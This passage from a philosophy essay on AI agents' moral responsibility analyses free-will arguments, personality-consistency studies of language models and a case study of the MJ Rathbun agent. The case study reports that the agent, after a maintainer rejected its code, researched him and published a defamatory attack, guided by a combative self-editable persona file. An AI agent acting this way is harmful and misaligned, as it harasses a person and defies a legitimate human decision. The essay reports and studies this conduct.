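Keshet agrees that randomness isn't freedom. Despite his paper's title, his argument that language models aren't morally responsible doesn't depend on sampling and would apply equally to a model at temperature zero. Its first premise is that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments. Someone who deliberately deceives another person has committed himself to a course of action, however bad, and his victim can demand that he answer for it, whereas someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

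Keshet's next premise is that commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action. In philosophy, "intentionality" means being about something. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A woman's thought that there is a dog in the yard has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her. If there is no dog, she is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that gives a wrong reading has malfunctioned. Self-attributed action means that the agent can take what it does as its own. For example, someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has broken it, and own up to it or repudiate it.

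He adds that responsibility needs no free will beyond this kind of agency. His remaining premise is that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to attribute actions to themselves. Training teaches them statistical patterns among tokens. Keshet draws on John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding them, and on Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could mean anything. Keshet also thinks a transformer has no single point of view from which it endorses or disowns what it writes. He extends this to reasoning models, which may produce several lines of working and keep the most common answer, because picking an answer by its frequency or score is not weighing reasons. He concludes that these systems are not responsible for anything.

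The premise about commitment is plausible as a claim about agents, but less plausible as a claim about every act. Randy didn't commit himself to forgetting, but he is the sort of person who makes promises and can be sorry for breaking them. The problem is the premise about transformers.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in neurons or in silicon. Keshet replies that a system may match a person in its inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output, so that match wouldn't satisfy them either. List cites a study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark that found internal representations in language models of where places are and when events happened, which stayed much the same however the prompt was worded. He also cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann,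 who think that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical matter, since representing the world accurately would help them predict text. None of this proves that the representations mean anything to the model. But Keshet says that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, and if so, describing the physical process is not enough to rule it out. He needs to say what the model's states lack. If the answer is consciousness, his argument depends on a claim about machine consciousness that he has not defended.

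His reply to compatibilists has a similar weakness. Keshet accepts their view of determinism but says that transformers fail even their test, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what they do. But both descriptions can be true at once, as they can with Randy's neurons and his reasons. Experiments can establish whether an agent's conduct changes when the reasons change. Keshet would say that the model still doesn't recognise reasons as reasons. He points out that it may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without reconciling the two. That is a fair complaint about many models and many people, but it concerns consistency, which researchers can also measure.

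Keshet also describes training as practice in predicting the next token of texts that people wrote, and says that models do not sample during training. This is true only of the first and longest stage. Developers then commonly put a model through reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers by sampling, a program or another model grades them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. When Thinking Machines trained a model this way to solve mathematics problems, small numerical differences between the software that wrote the answers and the software that adjusted the weights made the training collapse partway through unless the company corrected for them.

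At least some of a current model's tendencies come from the results of its own attempts, and an agent that runs a search or a program also receives information from outside its training text. This weakens the picture of a closed system that only copies patterns in human writing, but it doesn't show that the model can make commitments. Rewards can also teach a pigeon to peck a key without the pigeon committing to anything. Keshet could correct his account of training and keep his conclusion, but he would then need to explain why reinforcement learning cannot produce the kind of agency he has in mind.

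### Functional free will

By contrast, Martela (2025) argues in *Artificial intelligence and free will* that some agents built on language models already have functional free will. He uses List's three conditions. The agent must act toward goals on the basis of mental states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and its mental states must control what it does. The test is whether people need to assume that a system meets these conditions in order to explain its behaviour.

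Martela's examples are Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary assassin drone. Voyager sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and revises its tactics when something goes wrong. Knowing what it is trying to make explains why it is digging better than reading its weights does. Martela concludes that Voyager has functional free will, though he doesn't claim that it is conscious or that its intentions can override physics.

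List says that a chess computer doesn't have free will, because a simple rule that assigns a move to each position explains its play just as well. But if an agent has free will only because its workings are too complicated to explain in any other way, a better tool for reading its weights could remove its free will without changing the agent. List partly answers this objection by treating a good explanation as evidence of a capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He then needs to say what that capacity is, independent of anyone's explanation.

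List's condition of control is more definite. Suppose someone raises her arm in a committee because she intends to vote yes. Her intention controls the action if she would not have raised her arm without that intention, and would still have raised it in similar circumstances where she had the intention. Voyager could meet this condition whenever changing its goal reliably changes what it does. Al's agent at T = 1 has trouble meeting it, because the same goals and beliefs produce a confession on one run and a lie on the next. By this standard, an agent that acts the same way on every run has more control over its actions than one whose actions vary randomly.

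Functional free will may be enough to predict what an agent does, but blame requires more. List thinks that some animals have free will in his sense but doesn't hold them morally responsible, because responsibility also requires the capacity for moral thought. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, an announcement of Martela's study, concludes in its headline that people need to give AI "a moral compass". Martela and Keshet can therefore both be right. An agent could have goals that explain its behaviour and still be unable to commit itself to anything.

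### Values that somebody else installed

If determinism or chance excused AI agents, it would probably excuse people too. Design looks like a better excuse, because engineers decided what sort of character the agent would have, and no one decided that for Randy.

Pereboom's best-known argument uses four stories in which a man named Plum kills a woman named White (Turyn 2026, *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*). In the first, neuroscientists alter Plum's brain states to make him reason more selfishly than he otherwise would, and he decides to kill White. In the second, they program him at birth so that he will often reason selfishly. In the third, he grows up in a community that encourages selfishness. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum is clearly not responsible in the first story, and that no step from one story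 to the next makes a relevant difference. He concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either.

In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic universe and assembles a zygote so that the man who grows from it, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Ernie grows up with normal powers of reasoning and does what she planned. If Diana's plan means that he isn't responsible, it is hard to see why an ordinary person in the same universe would be, since earlier events fixed that person's actions just as firmly.

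Both arguments use designed agents to raise doubt that ordinary people are morally responsible. Someone who only wants to excuse AI agents needs only the claim that the designed agents aren't responsible. A trained model resembles several of those agents at once. Its first training, on huge quantities of human writing, is a little like Plum's upbringing in a bad community. Its later training, when a developer selects for the behaviour it wants, is closer to programming him at birth. An instruction an operator adds to the context just before the agent acts is more like the neuroscientists' interference.

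These cases also differ from AI development. Diana knows exactly what Ernie will do, whereas models often surprise their developers. The neuroscientists want White dead, whereas few developers want the harm their agents cause. These differences matter a good deal for blaming the designer, but probably not much for blaming the agent. If the neuroscientists had made Plum selfish by accident, while trying to cure his headaches, he would have as good an excuse as before.

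Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, apply the argument from design to machines. They notice that philosophers keep naming capacities that robots lack, and that engineers keep promising to build them. So they assume a robot has all of these capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on values, and argue that it might still not be responsible because of how it came to have them. They borrow a case from Mele about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day because she values the work. Beth was more relaxed until brainwashers gave her Ann's values without her consent. The two are now psychologically alike, but only Ann is autonomous. Mele, in *Manipulated Agents*, likewise argues that two agents who are alike when they act may differ in responsibility because of how they became that way.

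Beth's case is convincing largely because the brainwashers overrode her own values. A model in its first training has no earlier values to override, so it is closer to Ernie or a child than to Beth, and people don't choose their first values either. The comparison with Beth fits better when somebody retrains a finished model to have a different character, but even then one would have to show that the old character was the model's own in a way that the new one isn't.

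Compatibilists have answered Pereboom in two ways. Some take a hard line and accept that a manipulated agent can be responsible. McKenna (2014) defends this view in *Resisting the manipulation argument* but admits that the opposite judgment is attractive. On this view, if Plum still understands what he is doing, weighs his reasons and would have responded to better ones, the bad character the neuroscientists gave him does not excuse him. The same would hold for an AI agent that met the compatibilist's conditions, whoever had trained it.

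Others take a soft line and look for a difference between the stories. John Martin Fischer accepts that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him directly, but thinks he can be responsible when they programmed him at the start. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Pereboom tries to push Fischer toward the hard line by arguing that Plum's way of reasoning is about equally his own in both cases. If Fischer is right, only interference at the time of action excuses an agent, so training in itself does not. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the directly manipulated Plum isn't even acting intentionally.

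The design argument therefore gives AI agents a special excuse only on a fairly narrow range of views. Pereboom excuses the agent along with everyone else. McKenna and Fischer don't think design excuses it, so they would have to ask whether it has the other capacities that responsibility requires. To excuse the agent and still blame JoJo, someone would have to think that deliberate design excuses an agent but ordinary upbringing doesn't. The argument is only about whether the agent deserves blame, so an agent it excuses may still be ruthless, like Tesber the taxi.

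Turyn's soft-line account is easy to apply to an operator's instructions. A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, but the packing keeps it from breaking. Philosophers say the packing masks the glass's fragility. Similarly, a handcuffed paramedic still knows how to save a patient, and nobody blames him for failing to do so unless he handcuffed himself. Turyn argues that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability to decide based on reasons in the same way. Determinism doesn't mask that ability, so the ordinary Plum doesn't have this excuse.

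On this account, an order never to admit a mistake might mask an agent's tendency to be honest, in which case the operator who wrote the order would bear most of the blame for the lie to Al. Masking comes in degrees, though, and the order doesn't excuse an agent that would have lied anyway. The investigator can delete the order from the context and run the agent again, preferably many times and at more than one temperature, to see how often it confesses.

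## The coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had turned down some code it offered. Shambaugh is one of the volunteers who maintain Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. He described the incident in four blog posts on The Shamblog, all under the title *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He is the injured party, but he gives the evidence against his own reading as well as for it. The agent also worked in public on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, so the outline of the case is fairly solid. An investigator could learn a lot more by restoring the agent's context and running it again, but nobody outside has the logs to do so.

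### The code and the attack

Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI agent a personality and leave it to work alone, sometimes for a week at a time. On Tuesday 10 February, Rathbun proposed a small change to Matplotlib that would stack columns of numbers faster. In *Two Hours of War* (2026), a post on its own blog, Rathbun reported that the change cut the time for this operation from 20.63 microseconds to 13.18, a saving of 36 per cent.

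Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib's reviewers can't keep up with the amount of poor AI-written code, so they require a human who can show that they understand any change. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the task also had the label "Good first issue". Shambaugh explains that he had set it aside for beginners and had spent longer describing the problem than it would have taken him to fix it. The maintainers later decided that the gain depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted the change from anyone.

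The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted a 25 per cent speedup from him, and on that basis it accused him of hypocrisy. It attributed his decision to insecurity and fear that a machine would replace him. The agent invented some of the details and took others from a search for personal information about him. It then posted a link to the attack under the closed request. In *Two Hours of War*, dated the same day as the attack, it described all this as a "counterattack" and reproduced its search commands under the comment "Research the target". A list of lessons at the end included "Fight back".

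The attack did some damage. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. In a reply under the pull request, he told the agent that the post was wholly inappropriate but that he would extend it "grace", according to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026).

On Wednesday an apology appeared on the agent's blog. *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026), as copied on the website Longterm Wiki, says that the agent "crossed a line", that maintainers have good reasons for the limits they set, and that the agent should have asked for clarification instead of escalating. The apology also includes a promise to read each project's policies before contributing, and to write about the work and not the people. The agent then continued sending code to other projects.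 The Register could not establish whether the agent or a human had written the apology. The sources disagree about whether the attack stayed on the blog. The Register found that it had disappeared, but Shambaugh later wrote that it had stayed up after the apology.

### What the operator claims

The operator came forward anonymously later that month. In an account reproduced on The Shamblog, they describe the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They ran it on a virtual machine, separate from their personal data, and told it to set its own reminders to look for bugs, write code and answer comments. It kept a blog so that they could read what it was doing. Their messages to it were five to ten words long. When the agent told them about a comment on its work, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

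They deny ordering the attack or reading it in advance. One line of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say", presumably because they left out a "not". They told the agent "you should act more professional" when it reported that people were angry, and say they did nothing more.

Nobody can check most of this. GitHub's records show what the account did and when, but not what anyone told it to do. The Shamblog uses these records to reconstruct a continuous 59-hour stretch of activity, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack eight hours in. That is good evidence that software was generating the activity, but weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, since an operator could have sent a one-line order in the seventh hour.

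Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without anyone directing or approving it, 20 per cent that the operator did, and 5 per cent that a human was pretending to be an agent. The Shamblog supports the first explanation with the speed of the research, the style of the prose, and the fact that the agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the aim was trolling. But the operator is anonymous, waited six days and had an incentive to play down their part. The odds look reasonable, though they are one man's estimate, made without private evidence.

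Shambaugh thinks exactly what happened doesn't matter much, because harassment that is easy to carry out and hard to trace is dangerous either way. He is right about the danger, but blame depends heavily on whether someone maliciously ordered the smear or carelessly failed to supervise the agent.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down. By the time he wrote about the request, the account had gone inactive, most likely because the operator had switched the agent off. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's apology to Shambaugh, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you", and a farewell to the agent: "we had good intentions, but things just didn't work out".

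### A character in plain text

OpenClaw agents have a personality file called SOUL.md, which they read at the start of each session. The default version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Rathbun's copy, which The Shamblog prints in full, replaces the second sentence with "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" Other lines instruct the agent to have strong opinions, call things out, champion free speech and swear when it fits. One, headed "Don't stand down", tells it not to let humans or other AIs bully it. The "Only Real Rule" forbids being an asshole or leaking private material, and allows everything else.

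Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file is. People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, an elaborate trick for getting round its safety training, and he found no sign of one here. Even so, he thinks the file explains the attack fairly well, since an agent with instructions like these had just had its code rejected.

It is unclear who wrote the file. The spelling mistakes suggest that a person wrote the line about the programming God, but many other lines read like a model's prose. The agent could also edit the file, which contains the sentence "This file is yours to evolve" and an instruction to tell the user about any change. The operator does not know when "Don't stand down" or the line about free speech was added, and says that the agent spent some time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In a post called "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out",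 the agent wrote of the file, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me."

The file was only part of what made up Rathbun. The agent's blog and other saved text could carry information from one session to the next. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Rathbun's name and manner could therefore stay the same while the model changed. Different companies' models may have written the attack and the apology.

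### Hume on actions that perish

David Hume gave the classic reason for thinking that blame needs a lasting character. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and again in *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he observed that actions are "temporary and perishing". An insult, for example, is over as soon as it is spoken. Hume thought that anger at the speaker afterwards makes sense only if the insult was caused by something in his character or disposition, which still connects him to it. Without such a cause, Hume held, a person is not answerable for an act, even if the act is bad.

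Hume argued against people who thought responsibility requires uncaused choices. If a man's crimes had no cause in his character, Hume replied, he would be as innocent after the worst of them as on the day he was born. By the same reasoning, a lie that depends on a random draw is weak evidence of the character of the agent that told it.

He supported the argument with examples of how people ordinarily blame one another. They blame a man less for what he does by accident or in ignorance, because the cause ends with the act. They blame him less for a hasty act than for a planned one, because a quick temper may last all his life but only shows itself now and then. They forgive a man who repents, provided his conduct changes too. Hume argued that a crime makes someone guilty only as evidence of bad principles in his mind, and the reformed man no longer has those principles.

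Earlier in the *Treatise*, Hume had described the self as a bundle of perceptions with no simple thing underneath, so a machine doesn't fail his test just because it lacks an unchanging soul. But he also assumed that anger is properly directed at a creature with thought and consciousness. Rathbun may fail for that reason alone, even if its character was lasting.

### Where the attack came from

The instance that wrote the post is the most direct candidate for blame, since it had Shambaugh's refusal in its context and produced 1,100 words about him. But it is a poor candidate by Hume's standard, because it probably stopped running soon afterwards. Its tendencies came from the model's weights and the text it had read, and they remained there after it stopped.

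The weights do last, but a commercial or widely shared model would have been serving many other people at the same time, presumably without insulting them. According to Shambaugh, ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write a piece like this for someone who asks on their websites. If a model writes a smear only after reading a file like Rathbun's and then being turned down, it has a bad disposition that appears only under particular conditions. Many people also behave well until somebody flatters them and then crosses them. An investigator who had the logs and the name of the model could measure how strong the disposition was, but nobody can say which company's training is at fault without that information.

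The persona fits Hume's account best. It could survive a change of model, and its touchy self-importance explains the tone of the attack. But Rathbun attacked one person, then apologised and went back to work, which is weak evidence of a settled trait. How steady a model's personality is under repeated testing is a further question. Rathbun's instructions also conflicted, and anyone who had read the file beforehand could have expected it to follow the rule against being an asshole.

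The personality file was the easiest part of Rathbun to inspect, but it would be silly to blame a file, which does nothing until a model reads it. It is more like a childhood in that it shapes character, except that anyone with access can rewrite it in a minute. Who wrote "Don't stand down" affects how much blame the operator deserves. Its authorship matters less when judging the persona, if Altehenger and colleagues are right that Travis the taxi driver is ruthless whatever made him so. An agent that added the line to its own file after time on Moltbook would be no less belligerent than one whose operator had typed it.

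The operator does have a lasting character in Hume's sense. Someone who gives a machine a blog and a combative personality, then tells it not to ask before replying to people, shows little concern for what it says to strangers. An early operator might fairly say that the attack itself surprised them. But that does not excuse leaving the agent running for six more days, which the operator has never explained.

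GitHub lets people set up accounts for machines as long as the account holder is responsible for what the account does, a spokesperson told The Register. Under this rule, the operator is accountable for the attack even if the attack is not evidence of the operator's opinion of Shambaugh. The company did not say whether account holders have to answer inquiries, and the holder of this account stayed anonymous.

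### Two replies to Hume

Shambaugh judged the attack without knowing anything about Rathbun's character, and he didn't need to know. People often judge this way. Someone who sees a stranger kick a dog condemns him without asking whether he is usually gentle. The philosophers Luvisotto and Roessler discuss this challenge to Hume. A defender of Hume could say that the onlooker is guessing at the stranger's character from one act, and would take the judgment back on learning that the stranger was sleepwalking.

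That accounts for the sleepwalker, but not for the gentle man who lost his temper once and kicked a dog. Most people would still say that he did something cruel and owes someone an apology, if only the dog's owner. His motive at the moment of the kick seems to be what matters, whether or not it lasted. Hume can allow that the man deserves less blame, but he has a harder time explaining why the man deserves any if the cruelty lasted only a minute.

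This reply makes the instance a better candidate, because something that runs for two hours could be spiteful for that long. It would still need a motive, and whether it has one depends on disputed theories of desire, as does whether a self-driving taxi can want anything.

Another reply is that Hume explained only attributability. His argument leaves answerability and accountability open, and in Rathbun's case each kind of responsibility may fall to a different party. The spite is attributable to the persona, if it is attributable to anything. The operator is accountable for releasing the agent and leaving it running. Answerability is harder to assign, because although Shambaugh could ask a later instance why it had attacked him, that instance would have to work out the answer from saved text, like a new press officer defending a predecessor's statement. Smith, who thinks answerability is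 the only kind of moral responsibility, could take this as a sign that the agent was never responsible at all.

### What the agent meant by "I"

When a language model writes "I", the word could refer to the weights, the running instance or the persona. *The Artificial Self* (2026) examines how models draw the boundary of their own identity. Rathbun drew this boundary in two different places within days. In the apology, it used "I" for both the agent that had attacked Shambaugh and the one that regretted it. In a later comment, quoted on The Shamblog, the agent wrote that it "was deployed by MJ (crabby-rathbun)" and that MJ had told it not to waste tokens on arguments, as if Rathbun were its boss rather than itself. Shambaugh thinks the comment is confused and doesn't give it much weight.

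If a model's own view of its boundary determined who had acted, an agent could escape blame by redescribing itself. People can't do this. A man who says he was a different person last week still has to pay for the window he broke. But where the model draws its boundary could matter for correction. An instance that reads its notes as a record of its own conduct, rather than someone else's, can treat the apology in them as a promise it has to keep.

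Tim Duffy argues that the instance bears responsibility. One reason to agree is that only the instance that wrote the attack had the refusal, the personality file and the search results together in its context, so only it could have responded to the reasons against publishing. But if he is right, the culprit had probably stopped running before most people read the post. An apology from a later instance would then come from something that had done nothing wrong, much as a government may apologise for what an earlier one did. Shutting down the account would affect only later instances. Blaming the instance that wrote the attack might still be fitting, since people can blame the dead, but blame could not reform it.

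If the persona acted, the apology came from the right party, and people can ask whether Rathbun kept its word. If the model acted, everyone who uses that model is dealing with the party responsible for the attack, and only the model's developer can retrain it.

### Whether the apology changed anything

For Hume, repentance counts when conduct changes with it. Rathbun made no further attacks, which is somewhat encouraging, but it was active for only about another week. The personality file gives more reason for doubt, because the version that the operator released still contained "Don't stand down" and had no line about asking for clarification or checking a project's rules on contributions. If that was the current version, the file that defined the agent's character never included the lessons of the apology. The agent's blog had two sets of lessons with the same date, one in favour of fighting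 back and one against escalating.

In its later comment, the agent argued that it could not be corrected as an employee can, because a boss can retrain or dismiss an employee but an operator can only add a note to an agent's instructions. In fact, an operator can also rewrite the personality file, change the model or switch the agent off. The agent was partly right, though, because none of these options is much like telling off someone who will remember it. The agent also claimed that a boss who says "don't do that again" afterwards is less responsible than one who urged restraint beforehand, but the reverse is true.

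Shambaugh contrasts this with what happened when the technology site Ars Technica covered his story and attributed quotations to him that an AI had made up. The site admitted the error, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh presents this as accountability working properly, because the site and the reporter have names and reputations they want to keep, whereas Rathbun was "ephemeral, editable" and easy to copy.

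The maintainer says on The Shamblog that he wrote his reply to the agent mostly to teach future agents that came across the page how to behave, though it reads like a reproach to someone who might take it to heart. Those agents were probably a better audience than Rathbun, whose next session might not have included any of the reply.

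## Personality tests given repeatedly to language models

Rathbun's single attack on a maintainer is weak evidence of the lasting character that Hume thought blame requires. Researchers can gather far more evidence about a model than about most people, because they can ask it the same question hundreds of times. The model cannot keep its answers consistent by copying earlier ones unless those are in its context.

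In *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, Kasirzadeh and McGeer distinguish the strength of a disposition from its robustness. A disposition is strong if it nearly always shows under the conditions that bring it out, and robust if a wide range of conditions bring it out. A dog that always sits for its master but ignores everyone else has a strong disposition to sit that is not very robust. Similarly, a model could give the same answer a hundred times to one wording of a question and a different answer when the question is reworded.

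### The same questions in a different order

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave language models two questionnaires that psychologists use on people. The Big Five Inventory has 44 statements, such as "Tends to be lazy", and measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The Short Dark Triad has 27 statements, such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way", and measures Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Each model rated how well each statement applied to it, from 1 to 5. The models ranged from 1 billion to well over 600 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights.

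For the main test, the researchers put the statements in 250 random orders. They presented the statements one at a time in a single conversation, so the model had its earlier answers in its context. The temperature was zero, so the differences between runs came almost entirely from the order of the statements. Reordering alone shifted the scores considerably. Larger models varied less, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

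A standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their average. Suppose a model rates "Can be somewhat careless" 2 in 225 of the 250 runs and 3 in the other 25. The average is 2.1, and the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. The standard deviation would also be 0.3 if the answer jumped from 1 to 5 about once in 177 runs and was otherwise always 1, which would be more worrying in a question about manipulation.

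Tosato and colleagues warn that rare answers, two or three standard deviations from the average, could appear as sudden changes in behaviour. But if the standard deviation is 0.3, an answer three standard deviations from the average is only 0.9 points away on the scale, so a standard deviation of that size doesn't show that extreme answers occur. The claim about very large models also rests on few models. Llama 3.1 405B was the only one above 400 billion parameters in the main test, because the researchers used DeepSeek's models only to study reasoning, at a temperature of 0.6.

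They also tried several ways to make the answers more consistent. Letting a model reason before it answered usually made it less consistent, apparently because it produced a different justification on each run, which led to a different rating. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the context made the four largest models more consistent and the 19 smaller ones less consistent. Rewriting the statements to suit software, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", made no significant difference. Models varied less when told to act as a Buddhist monk than as the default assistant, and varied more when told to act as someone with schizophrenia.

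Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architecture for consistent behaviour. Their results don't establish this, since the study was not designed to compare architectures and the larger models were more consistent. No person took the test 250 times either, so the human scores show how much people differ from one another, not how much one person's answers would vary.

### Moral answers in a hundred roles

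Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025, since revised), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured how much a model's answers vary within one persona separately from how much they change between personas. They used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, answered on a scale from 0 to 5. Each of 15 models answered every question ten times in each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1.

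Moral robustness is a measure of how closely the ten answers agree when the persona stays the same:

R = 1 / σ̄

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the ten answers, averaged over all personas and questions. Moral susceptibility is a measure of how much the answers change from one persona to another:

S = average of τ(q) over all questions q

The researchers compute τ(q) as the standard deviation, across personas, of the model's mean answers to question q. Suppose a model always rates obedience 4 when it plays a priest and 1 when it plays a pirate. Its answers never vary within a role, so its robustness is infinite, but its susceptibility on that question is 1.5. Costa and colleagues' "robustness" is therefore closer to what Kasirzadeh and McGeer call strength.

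| Family (developer) | Moral robustness | Moral susceptibility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 92.0–107.7 | 0.75 |
| Gemini (Google) | 10.0–27.7 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 9.8–14.5 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama (Meta) | 4.4–4.6 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 3.3–4.1 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok (xAI) | 3.3 | 0.77–0.92 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much more robust than Grok 4. A model would get Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of about 108 if one in ten of its answers were a point off for 3 per cent of the combinations of persona and question, and its answers never varied for the other combinations. It would get Grok 4's score if one in ten answers were a point off for about 96 per cent of the combinations.

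Model family explained nearly all of the variation in robustness, and model size explained none. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from post-training, the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. This is plausible, but companies also differ in their earlier training, and the Claude result is based on two models. The measure also depends heavily on temperature. As the temperature falls toward zero, every model's robustness rises without limit, even though its weights stay the same.

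Susceptibility varied much less, and the differences between families were not statistically significant. Costa and colleagues think it comes mostly from pretraining, for which all developers use broadly similar text. A high score need not count against a model's character, since the researchers had told it to play a part. Susceptibility matters more for an agent like Rathbun, whose operator gave it a part and left it to deal with strangers.

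### Whether the answers predict conduct

A questionnaire records what a model writes about itself, which may have little to do with what it does, just as Randy could truthfully say he considers himself reliable and still forget the bourbon.

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) used tasks from psychology to test whether language models' self-reported traits predict their behaviour. In one task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some bring rewards and others penalties. In another, it answers a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user's contrary opinion, to test whether it defers to the user. Across 12 models, only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50 per cent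 expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had almost no effect on how often it deferred to the user.

Much the same team then considered whether the Big Five was the wrong test, because it measures broad traits that predict particular actions poorly even in people. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about specific attitudes and intentions, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. They measured how well the answers matched behaviour as a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. When the questions and the task came in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across tasks on risk, honesty and sycophancy (going along with the user), which is about as good as in people. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing about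 the models' behaviour.

The correlation between the models' self-descriptions and their behaviour weakened when the researchers asked the questions in one conversation and set the task in another. It fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty, which they tested through the model's confidence in its factual answers, but from 0.47 to roughly zero for sycophancy. Across all the tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still had a clearly positive correlation. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not restore the match with behaviour in any of the other nine models.

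If an agent assures Al that it won't just tell him what he wants to hear, the assurance may therefore not change how it behaves in the next session. Criticism that gets the agent to state a better intention could also leave its later behavior unchanged.

In a fourth task, on social stereotypes, when a model expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias, it tended to make more stereotyped associations, even in a separate conversation. Its behaviour on the task was almost perfectly repeatable, with a correlation of 0.98 between sessions, so a model can evidently have a very stable tendency and still describe it wrongly.

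In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) tested newer systems, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. The scores were very steady, with correlations of at least 0.965 between runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 answers to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the traits the questionnaire measured.

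The models' descriptions of themselves barely matched people's ratings of them, with an average correlation of 0.09. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For caution it was −0.14, even though the human ratings of caution were the most reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. With only 25 models and 20 requests, the correlations for single traits are imprecise, but the low average makes a strong connection unlikely.

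Self-report questionnaires are therefore a poor test of a model's character. This weakens the case for instability as well as the case for stability, because a model whose self-ratings vary could still behave consistently. The human raters found fairly consistent differences in how the models behaved, and claims about a model's character should rest on this kind of behavioral evidence.

### How steady people are

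People aren't always much more consistent. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. A child who cheated in one setting was often honest in another, and the average correlation between two such tests was about 0.23. Walter Mischel reviewed a wider range of evidence in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that the correlation between questionnaire scores and other measures of conduct was typically between 0.2 and 0.3. Kocielnik and colleagues put the usual upper limit for broad traits at about 0.2. The view that situations explain behavior better than broad traits do became known as situationism.

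The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used these findings to argue against theories of ethics that rely on virtues such as honesty and courage. Harman argued in 1999 that there may be no character traits of the ordinary kind. In *Lack of Character* (2002), Doris took the milder position that people have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but that few have anything as broad as honesty. If either is right, requiring broad and lasting character for moral responsibility would excuse Randy as well as the machines.

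The usual reply is that a single act is a poor measure of a trait, much as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows. The psychologist Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behaviour looks far more stable when it is averaged over many days. A standard formula from the theory of testing explains why. If single tests correlate with one another at r, the average of k tests correlates with the average of another k similar tests at

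kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

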